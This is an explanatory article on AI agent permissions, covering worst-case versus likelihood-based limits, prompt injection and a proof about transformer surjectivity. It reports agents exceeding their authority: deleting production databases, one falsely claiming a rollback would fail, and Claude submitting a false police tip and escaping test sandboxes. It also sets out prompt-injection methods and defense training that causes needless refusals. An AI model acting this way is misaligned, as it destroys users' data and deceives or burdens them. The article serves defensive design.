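# Designing AI agent permissions: worst-case assumptions and bounded capabilities

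## AI agents, permissions and two ways of setting limits

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software. The model reads and picks an action, and the software carries it out. A chatbot's answer goes to a person who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's output goes to a program that sends the email, changes the database record or deletes the file. Whoever builds the agent therefore has to decide its permissions in advance, meaning which of the model's chosen actions the program will carry out and whose accounts it will use.

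Builders limit an agent's permissions in two ways. Under a worst-case assumption, they suppose that the model may produce any output, however unlikely, and grant only what would be tolerable if it did. Under likelihood-based permission, they measure or judge how often the model goes wrong and grant authority when harmful use of it looks rare enough. Many systems mix the two, and an outsider often cannot tell which one a system mainly relies on. The difference matters when someone untrusted chooses what the agent reads, because a record of a million harmless actions, though good evidence about ordinary use, is poor evidence of how the agent will behave then.

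### How text becomes an action

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments, and other software executes the call.

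A tool called send_email might have two arguments, one for the recipient and one for the body. To call it, the model outputs the tool's name, an address and some text. The application reads this request and sends the message through the mail server, using a credential (a password, key or token that proves the application may use the account). The application then adds the outcome to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which makes another call or finishes. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for OpenAI's models. The model works from the tool's schema and the results, so it does not need to see the credential or the code behind the tool.

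When a developer runs a tool, their own code receives each of the model's requests before it is executed and can block it. But Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers and usually passes the result to the model before the developer's application receives anything. A developer who wants their own code to check each search before it happens can define their own search tool and run it in the application.

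Tools also differ greatly in how much they can do. A weather tool accepts a place name, while a shell tool accepts any command the computer will run. A shell tool can therefore allow more effects than fifty narrow tools, even if it takes only one text argument.

### Ability, authority and action space

Capability bounding means limiting an agent's ability, authority or action space before it runs. Ability is what the model can do, regardless of what anyone permits. A model that never learned to write working attack code cannot break into a server that way, even on a machine with no restrictions. Authority is what the surrounding system permits through credentials, permissions and available tools. A very able model with only a read-only token still cannot delete a record. The action space is the set of actions, with all their possible arguments, that the agent's output can cause.

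Schemas are the simplest way to shape an agent's action space. A developer can restrict an argument to a fixed list of values, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit for a temperature unit. OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model supply what the application already knows. If the customer has already picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no arguments, and the application should fill in the order number. OpenAI gives this advice to improve accuracy, but it also improves security, because a model that someone has tricked can still trigger a refund, but only for that order.

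An agent's authority can exceed its action space. Suppose an application holds an administrator's token but gives the model only a refund tool. As long as the application's code has no flaw, the model can do far less than the token allows. If the model also gets a shell on the same machine, where commands can read the token, its action space grows to everything an administrator can do. The token was over-privileged from the start, meaning it carried more authority than the task required, but this was hard to see while the model had only the refund tool. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) list over-broad tokens as the typical precondition for attacks through cloud services, where an intruder can move from one system to the next or run up bills.

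The word "capability" can cause confusion here because AI and computer security use it in nearly opposite ways. In AI it means ability. The International AI Safety Report, for instance, covers what general-purpose AI can do today and how its capabilities might change, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In computer security a capability is a piece of authority. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines it as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use some object. A security engineer can therefore remove a capability by revoking a token, but an AI researcher has to change the model. AI companies use both senses. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls for limits on an agent's "capabilities", but its example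 is how much money a customer service agent may refund, which is a matter of authority.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

Engineers had to limit untrusted programs long before language models existed. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, concluded that no commercial system could do this safely. Their designers had assumed that violations would be accidental and had built the controls accordingly. The panel asked for a design that would hold against a malicious user who already had access and could run any program.

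Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list is like a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough for analysts to test completely, since otherwise nobody would know whether it met the first two requirements.

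The panel gave an example of failure from a computer of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. That check was sound, but the operating system suspended it while handling input and output for a program. The operating system could not serve as the reference monitor during that time because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to test completely. For an AI agent, the counterpart of the reference monitor is a gate, a check outside the model that every action must pass before software executes it.

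Anderson's report also contains a warning about testing. The Air Force had used "tiger teams", experts who tried to break into systems. Anderson pointed out that a successful break-in proves a flaw, whereas a failed attempt proves nothing, and leaves the system's security simply unknown. (No known team had yet failed.)

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the companion idea, least privilege, its standard form three years later. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They wanted this mainly to limit the damage from accidents or errors. The principle is more modest than it sounds, because it leaves dangerous privileges in place when the job requires them.

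Both ideas also depend on knowing who is making a request. Anderson's monitor assumes that the system has identified the user correctly, and checks each request against that user's rights. This check is less reliable with an agent, because someone other than the user may have prompted a request that carries the right name and credential.

### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" for this problem. The day before, Riley Goodside had shown that an application asking GPT-3 to translate a sentence could end up doing something else if the sentence told the model to ignore its instructions. The attack worked because developers appended the user's text to their own instructions, and the model received both as a single piece of text.

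Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Applications can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. David C took the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written on behalf of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

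In Goodside's demonstration the attacker was the user, but the more serious form of attack on agents is indirect. Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, planted instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, and showed that the method worked against real products, including Microsoft's Bing chat. In this kind of attack, the user does nothing wrong and the attacker does not interact with the system directly. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch of authority, in which text from an outside source steers the agent although that source has no legitimate authority to direct it.

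In an example from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a user asks a coding assistant with web access and a shell to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant picks a project whose README file contains an instruction for AI systems to download and run a program from an attacker's site. If the application pastes the file into the model's context and passes the resulting command to the shell unchecked, the attacker's program runs on the user's machine. Least privilege alone would not have removed the shell, because it was a reasonable tool for the job.

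David C equates the impact of an attack with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. An agent that operates a web browser could do a lot of harm. OpenAI notes in a post about its Atlas browser that the agent can take many of the actions its user can, so a successful attack could in principle make it forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files in the cloud.

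### The two rules

The two approaches to permission are easier to compare as formulas. Let *A* be the set of actions that a builder is considering permitting. Let *L(a)* be the loss if the agent takes action *a* when it should not, and *p(a)* the chance that any one step is such a mistake. The agent takes *n* steps a month.

The worst-case rule permits *A* only if the largest loss in it is tolerable:

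max *L(a)* ≤ *T*, over all *a* in *A*

The likelihood-based rule permits *A* if the expected loss is tolerable:

*n* × Σ *p(a)L(a)* ≤ *B*, summing over all *a* in *A*

*T* is the largest single loss the builder could bear, and *B* is a monthly budget for losses. A firm that can easily absorb steady losses of $40,000 a month may not survive a single loss of $2 million.

The worst-case rule does not use *p*, so it forbids any action whose loss exceeds *T*, however well the agent has behaved before. The likelihood-based rule allows an action with any finite loss if *p* is small enough. If each action can cause a loss of at most *T*, then *n* actions can cause a loss of at most *n* × *T*. The worst-case rule therefore also limits expected loss, without anyone having to measure the model, but a low expected loss does not limit the worst case.

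Before anyone uses the worst-case rule, *A* has to include sequences of actions as well as single ones, because harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. Reading a confidential file does little damage by itself, and neither does posting text to a public website, but doing the first and then the second may be a disaster.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an agent that tidies a company's file storage takes 20,000 actions a month, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying data worth $2 million. These figures are invented.

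The expected number of disasters is 20,000 × 0.000001, or 0.02 a month, and the expected loss is 0.02 × $2 million, or $40,000 a month. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a month is 1 − 0.999999^20,000, or about 2%. Over a year, or 240,000 actions, the chance rises to about 21%. A company that saves $100,000 a month with the agent might accept this risk under the likelihood-based rule. Under the worst-case rule, it could accept the risk only if it could bear a $2 million loss, however unlikely that loss is.

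The one-in-a-million figure is hard to establish. To be 95% confident that an error rate is no higher than that, a tester needs to observe about three million actions without an error. At 20,000 actions a month, that would take twelve and a half years. Simulated tasks would be faster, but the accuracy of the estimate would then depend on how closely the simulation matched real tasks.

The builder could instead remove the agent's ability to delete files and give it a tool that moves them to a trash folder, which only a person can empty. If moving a file by mistake costs $500 of somebody's time to fix, then at the same error rate the expected loss falls from $40,000 a month to $10, and the worst single loss falls from $2 million to $500.

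An agent that can overwrite a file with a blank one, or that has a shell, can still destroy the file. If the folder empties itself after thirty days, someone has to notice the error before then. These all fall under Anderson's second requirement, that nothing may reach the protected thing without passing the check.

So far the errors have been accidents. An attacker changes the calculation completely, because *p* was never a property of the model alone. It is an average over the inputs that the agent ordinarily meets, and the attacker chooses the input. OpenAI describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that posed as a routine follow-up about restructuring materials and told the assistant to extract an employee's name and address and submit them elsewhere. In testing against ChatGPT, with one particular request from the user, it worked 50% of the time. That attack went after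 data and deleted nothing, but put its success rate into the example and one email carries an expected loss of $1 million. Ten such emails, if their chances are independent, succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. The agent's clean record up to that morning would still be perfectly accurate. (There is also a mathematical proof that, for common model designs, some input exists for almost any output.)

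Builders can measure how often attacks succeed and train the model until that rate falls, but the rate covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try. Anderson had the same objection to tiger teams. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, concede that training may reduce the rate of successful attacks, but argue that it cannot guarantee safety against inputs that an adversary picks. In the example, only the $500 figure still holds when an attacker picks the inputs.

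### Where the two approaches meet

The two approaches can be combined, since one concerns what the model might output and the other what that output can cause. A builder can try to make bad output rare and also limit the harm it does, which is roughly what OpenAI recommends. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns developers that agents can still make mistakes or be tricked after every mitigation, and advises care about the access they grant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI relies first on safety training, which it says defeats most of the attacks it knows of that try to send a user's information to a third party. When the training fails, a mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect that such information is about to be sent, and then either block the transmission or ask the user to confirm it. Safe Url still depends partly on likelihood because a detector can miss things, whereas the refund cap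 in OpenAI's customer service analogy doesn't depend on detection.

Worst-case designs also leave some risks uncovered. Bhattarai and Vu treat the model as untrusted and put a gate in front of its actions, so that an injection may produce an unsafe suggestion but never a forbidden action. They call this authorization security and distinguish it from overall safety, because the gate will still let a user who has permission to send email send a harmful one. The guarantee also assumes that the people who wrote the gate made no mistakes. The design moves some trust from the model to a much smaller program, which is an improvement if that program is small enough to check.

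Builders disagree about how much safety may depend on bad output being unlikely. Those willing to rely heavily on that can point out that a strict worst-case rule forbids much of what makes an agent useful, and that companies routinely give employees dangerous authority because they have a good record. The comparison with employees is weaker than it looks, at least from a security engineer's perspective, because an attacker can test attacks on a copy of the model until one works, then use that one on the agent.

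Recoverability is not a complete solution either, because many actions cannot be undone. Nobody can recall an email once its recipient has read it. The builder of an email assistant can restrict the recipients or have a person approve each message. Otherwise, safety depends partly on what the model is likely to write.

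## Damage by over-permissioned agents: deleted databases and actions on live websites

The invented file-tidying agent has real counterparts. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, whose online platform lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted a business app's database. In April 2026, a different coding agent deleted the data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Both agents deleted a production database, which a live service runs on, rather than one of the separate development or staging copies that programmers normally use for building and testing. No attacker was involved in either case. Each agent was working for its own user and had written instructions not to make unrequested changes, but little else prevented it from deleting the data.

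### Replit's shared database

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. The app used a database of executives and their companies. SaaStr says the database lost 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders don't know exactly what he asked for just before the deletion. But he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the live system, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway. When its database queries came back empty, it ran commands that destroyed the live data. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr complains that Replit gave users no way to enforce one.

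The agent had write access to the production database because of how the platform was designed. The agent needed a database to build the app, and Replit supplied one for both development and live use. SaaStr admits that nobody there had imagined the two would be "the same single database". Without that write access, the agent could not have caused the loss, but Lemkin could not have withheld it without stopping the work. He could not apply least privilege until Replit separated the development and production databases.

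Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered his data himself, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog, quotes a Fast Company article that credits Replit. The agent had told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. If he had believed this, he might have lost the data permanently. Fortune also reports the agent's explanation that it had panicked. That explanation deserves little weight because the model generated it after the deletion, just as it generated the false statement about the rollback.

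Within three days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a mode for planning with the agent without risking code. A published app now gets its own production database, according to Replit's documentation. Publishing still applies changes in the development database's tables and columns to the production database, so a mistaken change to them can presumably still reach production.

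SaaStr drew two conflicting lessons from the episode. One is that agents should never have direct access to production without explicit, temporary authorization. The other is that agents should start with minimal permissions and earn more by proving reliable, which is likelihood-based permission. An agent that had earned production access this way could still destroy the database with one bad command.

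### PocketOS's all-purpose token

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described his company's data loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after it happened. His agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it used a token it found in a file unrelated to the task to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took a single request and nine seconds.

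Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for his services, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He had not given the token to the agent, but the agent could read the file containing it and send requests over the internet, so it could do anything the token allowed. This is a real case of the combination described earlier, a shell and a readable administrator's token.

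There were written rules here too. In the text that Crane calls a confession, the model quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command. A human programmer would have understood the rule's purpose and stopped, but a program that enforced the rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion.

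Wiping a Railway volume deletes all its backups, according to the company's documentation, and the newest copy Crane could find at first was three months old. He restored that one and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. On Sunday he announced that the data was back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed his team had restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Railway keeps additional backups offsite in case of disasters such as a data center fire. Those backups limited the damage, but Crane had not known he could count on them.

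Crane and Railway disagree about whether he could have made a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no narrower scopes and that every one was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, replied that narrower tokens existed, although the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. A token could cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, down to a single environment such as staging. (Railway also had a separate system of specific permissions for outside apps.)

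A token confined to staging would have saved the production database. But it might not have worked for Crane's task if the web addresses he was managing belonged to the live service. Abdelwahab distinguishes the three kinds of token by where they work but mentions no limit on the operations they allow, so a production token for changing addresses might still have been able to delete volumes. Volume deletion was the one permission that made the loss possible and that Crane's task never needed.

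Railway's main fix was to make deletion reversible. It already waited 48 hours before permanently erasing volumes deleted through its dashboard, and it now does the same for deletions requested directly through its API. This protects customers whose tokens are still too broad, if they notice the deletion within 48 hours.

According to Crane, Cooper's first reply to the news was "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves, and Abdelwahab reports that Railway runs them continuously on its own agent. Those tests could not have helped PocketOS, because Crane was using another company's agent and Railway's interface carried out any request that came with a valid token.

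### Claude's actions on live websites

Agents can also do harm outside the company that runs them, which that company's backups can't undo. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), Anthropic disclosed four kinds of action by Claude on other people's systems. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data restricted to people with a token or a paid subscription, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found so far to be minimal.

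One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On July 18 the model reached a page with a tip form for an unsolved murder. It wrote in the form that it might have information and recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page didn't describe a suspect.

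Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A list of prohibitions fails wherever its writer forgot something, as the git rule did at PocketOS. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975 that designers start from no access and list what is allowed, because forgetting a permission causes a refusal that somebody soon notices, while a missing prohibition can go unnoticed for a long time.

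Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip through a website, and the police first heard of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). By then, 81 days had passed since the submission. The police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable"; Bot Mutiny gives the delay as two months. No investigator wasted time on the tip, but only because the website had treated it as spam, which was not one of Anthropic's safeguards.

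In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It is changing Claude's training as well. Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop. The training is meant to make this less likely, while removing internet access makes it impossible for the model to submit a form to a police website.

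Anthropic will keep live access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Monitoring can prevent a false tip only if it checks a form before it is submitted; checking the logs afterward would only shorten the delay that the police complained about. Anthropic could also run this kind of exercise on saved copies of web pages, which would rule out messages to real organizations but make the test less realistic.

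Anthropic considers these incidents much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed on July 30 and September 9. Fortune (2026) reported that, for the July disclosure, Anthropic went back over 141,006 evaluation runs that might have given Claude a way onto the internet. It found three incidents where the model had got out of a test environment and onto the open internet. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, a rate that might look acceptable under the likelihood-based rule if what the model did after getting out is ignored. Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was evaluating had got past their isolation and reached another company's systems, which shows that a bound can fail.

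### Authority used and authority granted

The command that deleted PocketOS's volume would have been proper if Crane had asked for it. Li and Zhao (2026) build a theory of agent safety on this observation in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*. A model can learn to recognize harmful text, such as disinformation, and refuse to write it, because the text is harmful whoever asks for it. But whether deleting an account does harm depends on whether the user authorized the deletion and on who gave the instruction, and neither fact appears in the command. Li and Zhao therefore argue that the harm of an action lies in the relation between the authority it uses and the authority the user granted.

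They judge an action *a* on three coordinates. Write auth(*a*) for the authority the action uses and *G* for the authority the user granted.

- Competence: *a* accomplishes what the user intended.
- Restraint: auth(*a*) ⊆ *G*, meaning that the action uses no authority outside the grant.
- Resistance: *a* does not carry out a malicious request or an instruction that someone planted in material the agent read.

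Li and Zhao call an action "aligned" only if it meets all three conditions. Evaluators usually score agents on whether they refuse malicious requests and comply with harmless ones. Li and Zhao show that such a score cannot detect a failure of restraint. Suppose two agents complete a harmless request to tidy a folder, one with a tool limited to that folder and the other with a tool that can change the whole account. Both agents get full marks because they complied with the request.

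The agent at PocketOS failed on restraint, because Crane had created the token for web addresses, and on competence, because he had never wanted anything deleted. It did not fail on resistance, since no outsider had influenced it. A test for prompt injection would have found nothing wrong. The Philadelphia tip is harder to classify. Claude made up tasks on web pages and performed them, as instructed, and nobody had planted an instruction. Whether it exceeded its grant depends on whether it was allowed to do everything its instructions did not mention. Li and Zhao's definition requires a *G* for comparison, and Anthropic had not fully specified one here.

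### Over-privilege in ordinary use

Li and Zhao support their position with three 2026 studies that they wrote themselves or with colleagues. *FORTIS*, one of the three, measured how often agents use more authority than a task requires when nobody is attacking them. The agents had to choose among skills (packaged instructions and tools for a kind of job) and then among tools with different amounts of authority. The strongest model chose the wrong skill for more than one request in three. Agents kept to least privilege from start to finish on under 15% of requests. They declined to act in fewer than 1.5% of cases, and when they made mistakes, they tended to choose too much authority.

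Li and Zhao attribute the pattern to the arguments that tools require. An agent typically has to specify a folder or account to call a narrow tool, but little or nothing to call a broad one, so the broad tool is easier to use. Agents also treated a request about several items as permission for an operation across all resources, and switched to a more powerful tool when a narrow one lacked some optional feature. If ease of use is the cause, a developer could reduce the problem by having the application fill in the folder or account, much as OpenAI advises for order numbers. Not offering the broad tool would be safer still.

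An agent that uses an account-wide tool to rename one file correctly does no harm, so the 15% figure doesn't mean that the other 85% of requests ended in damage. The user will probably never know that the agent had more access than it needed. But if the agent makes a mistake or someone tricks it, that tool can do much more damage than one limited to the file. Over-privilege raises the largest possible loss even when nothing has gone wrong, so a record of completed tasks will not reveal it.

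### When defense training makes an agent worse

*The Autonomy Tax*, another of the three studies, tested models given extra training to reject prompt injections. Li and Zhao describe an openly downloadable model that rejects more than 90% of attacks on a standard benchmark after this training. They then put such a model in an agent loop with a tool for deleting user accounts. A retrieved document contained a request to demonstrate the tool by removing a particular user, supposedly for quality testing. The original model refused, but the defense-trained model deleted the account, and attacks of this sort succeeded against it 78% of the time. According to Li and Zhao, the training had taught the model to look for words typical of attacks, and this request contained none.

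The defended agents also did worse at ordinary work, failing at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. At that point they had not read any outside content, so they must have been reacting to the user's own request. Later in a task, a single needless refusal could ruin it, because the software retried the step, the same words triggered the same refusal, and the agent eventually ran out of time. The share of tasks that timed out rose from 13% to as much as 99%.

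The remaining study, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked at single exchanges and found the same sensitivity to wording. Adding one word associated with attacks to a harmless prompt raised false refusals by up to 50%. The defenses also refused harmless text up to 90% of the time when it came late in the prompt. Measuring only the share of benchmark attacks they stopped would not have revealed these false refusals.

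These results show that defense training can make an agent less safe, but not that it usually does, because they cover particular training methods and come from one group of researchers.

### Whether training can teach restraint

Li and Zhao draw the much stronger conclusion that no training on inputs and outputs can make a model's actions safe, because the model's input doesn't include what the user has permitted or where each instruction came from. At best, the model learns surface features that correlate with danger. They argue that safety therefore has to come from outside the model, through a gate that checks each action against what the user has permitted.

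The argument is sound when the grant really is missing. Suppose two users tell an agent, in the same words, to clean up old files. One has authorized it to work in a single folder and the other in the whole account. An agent that sees only the words cannot tell these users apart, so it will either exceed the first user's grant or leave the second user's job unfinished.

But a developer can write the grant into the model's context, in a line such as "You may change files only in the Invoices folder." The same request under two different grants then gives the model two different inputs, and it can in principle learn to act differently on them. In Li and Zhao's terms, no rule that chooses *a* from the request alone can complete the task and respect every possible *G*, but choosing *a* from the request and *G* together is an ordinary learning problem. The same is at least partly true of an instruction's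 source, because an application can label which text came from the user and which came from a web page. Li and Zhao reply that the one defense that tried such a label did worse in deployment than no defense at all. That result is a reason to doubt the defense, but it does not make the task impossible.

Some of Li and Zhao's own evidence also counts against the strong claim. Scoring an agent for choosing too broad a tool requires knowing which tool was narrow enough. If the request and the tool descriptions show which tool that was, the model had the same information and chose badly, so training might correct the choice. In the account-deletion example, the original model refused to delete the account, and they credit it with judgment that the defense training took away. That judgment must have been in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Li and Zhao could answer that the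 original model also relied on surface features that happened to work in this case.

So the claim is too strong if it means that training cannot help, but it is more convincing as advice about what to rely on. Lemkin told the agent about his code freeze eleven times, in capital letters, and it still changed the code. Withholding delete permission from an agent's credential is more reliable, because any deletion attempted with that credential will fail even if the model exceeds a limit it has read.

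A gate also cannot check an action against a grant that nobody has written down, and Li and Zhao list how to express the grant for an open-ended task as an open question. If Anthropic had turned its instructions for the web test into a gate, word for word, the gate would have allowed the Philadelphia tip.

Li and Zhao also suggest that a good gate is a reason to remove the defenses trained into the model, because those defenses make it less competent. Removing them would be risky even with a perfect gate. Bhattarai and Vu concede that such a gate still lets through harmful actions that the user has permission to take. If an agent is allowed to submit tips to the police and no person reads them first, only the model's judgment can prevent a false one.

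## A proof that some input can produce almost any output

Li and Zhao doubt that training can make an agent's actions safe, because the model may not know what its user has permitted. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) gives a reason for doubt that applies even when the model has all the information it needs. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that in a transformer, the design behind most current language models, almost any output has some input that produces it, and that training cannot change this. The theorem supports the worst-case assumption less strongly than it seems to, because its inputs are lists of numbers that may be impossible to produce by typing.

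### Surjective functions and networks

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. In symbols, *f*: *X* → *Y* is surjective if for every *y* in *Y* there is an *x* in *X* with *f(x)* = *y*. On the real numbers, *x*³ is surjective because every real number has a real cube root, but *x*² is not, because no real number squares to −1.

A trained neural network is also a function. It takes in vectors (lists of numbers), and its weights determine which vectors come out. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every input, so not every network is surjective. Proving surjectivity for only a few special settings of the weights would be of little use, because training might never produce them. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore allow exceptions only if they have measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper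 takes up no area.

They call a design "almost always surjective" if, for all weights except a set of measure zero, the network can produce every output except a set of measure zero. They argue that training is random enough to make the exceptional weights extremely unlikely. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that fits this argument. Under mild conditions, if a transformer starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, its weights have probability zero of ending up in any given set of measure zero.

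### The proof

A transformer converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector it received. Before computing the adjustment, the layer normalizes the vector, which means that it shifts and rescales the vector to a standard size. Engineers call this arrangement Pre-LayerNorm:

*g(x)* = *x* + *f*(LN(*x*))

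Here *x* is the incoming vector, LN is the normalization and *f* is the part whose behavior the model learns in training. LN subtracts the average entry from every entry and rescales the result to length √*d*, where *d* is the number of entries. It then multiplies the entries by a learned vector γ and adds another, β. The length of LN(*x*) therefore never exceeds √*d*‖γ‖ + ‖β‖, however long *x* is. (The formula breaks down if all the entries of *x* are equal, so real implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

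Jiang and Haghtalab's central theorem is that *g* is surjective whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that *f*'s output makes no sudden jumps as its input changes. Nearly all modern networks are continuous. The proof has five steps.

1. LN(*x*) always lies in a ball of fixed size. A continuous function on such a ball is bounded, so the length of *f*(LN(*x*)) never exceeds some number *M*.
2. Pick any target output *y*. The task is to find an *x* with *x* + *f*(LN(*x*)) = *y*, or equivalently *x* = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)). Call the right-hand side *F(x)*.
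3. The length of *F(x)* is at most ‖*y*‖ + *M*. Let *R* = ‖*y*‖ + *M* + 1. Then *F* sends every point of the ball of radius *R* to a point in the same ball.
4. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. So some *x*\* satisfies *F(x*\**)* = *x*\*.
5. For this point, *x*\* = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*\*)), and therefore *g(x*\**)* = *y*.

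Brouwer's theorem is easy to see in one dimension. If a continuous function sends an interval into itself, its graph begins on or above the diagonal line where output equals input, and ends on or below it. The graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the function returns its input.

The function *g(x)* = *x* + 3 sin *x* has the same structure, with 3 sin *x* as the bounded adjustment. For a target of 100, *F(x)* = 100 − 3 sin *x*. Its value always lies between 97 and 103, so *F* maps that interval into itself and must have a fixed point there. The fixed point is about 100.4, and *g*(100.4) is about 100. The same argument works for a target of a million.

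The term 3 sin *x* never exceeds 3, so *g* can reach 100 only because it also adds *x* unchanged. Similarly, a transformer's normalization limits what the learned part receives, but the original vector skips normalization and is added to the output. Training can change which input produces a given output, but however much it changes *f*, some input will still produce that output.

### Which parts of a network are surjective

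Composing two surjective functions gives another surjective function, so Jiang and Haghtalab can prove the result one layer at a time and extend it to the whole stack. A transformer has two main kinds of layer: attention, which lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Neither kind is almost always surjective by itself, but both are surjective with Pre-LayerNorm.

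| Component or model | Surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention or MLP with Pre-LayerNorm | Yes | The input passes through and the layer adds a bounded amount |
| Stack of transformer blocks | Almost always | Each layer is surjective |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Almost always | For nearly all weights, large inputs give large outputs in every direction |
| Standard attention alone | No | For some weights, certain combinations of outputs are out of reach |
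| Two-layer MLP alone | No | For some weights, one output number cannot fall below a floor |
| Layer with normalization last | No | All outputs lie on a bounded surface |
| Image generator that refines noise without adding more | Almost always | Each step adds a bounded amount to the current image |

The floor in the MLP comes from its activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If an output number is a constant plus a sum of these values with positive weights, it can never fall below the constant. All-positive weights are rare in a wide network, but they take up a nonzero volume of the possible weights, so the definition does not allow them as exceptions.

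Placing normalization last changes the result because no part of the signal bypasses it. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, for almost all weights, one simple class of MLPs arranged this way can still reach every point on the bounded surface. They leave open whether this holds for a stack of such layers.

### Embeddings and typed prompts

An agent's user or attacker normally supplies text, whereas the theorem assumes the attacker can choose any input vector. Each token has one fixed embedding, so text can put only certain vectors into the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states, so these prompts produce about 10^50 separate points and miss almost all of a space that contains infinitely many.

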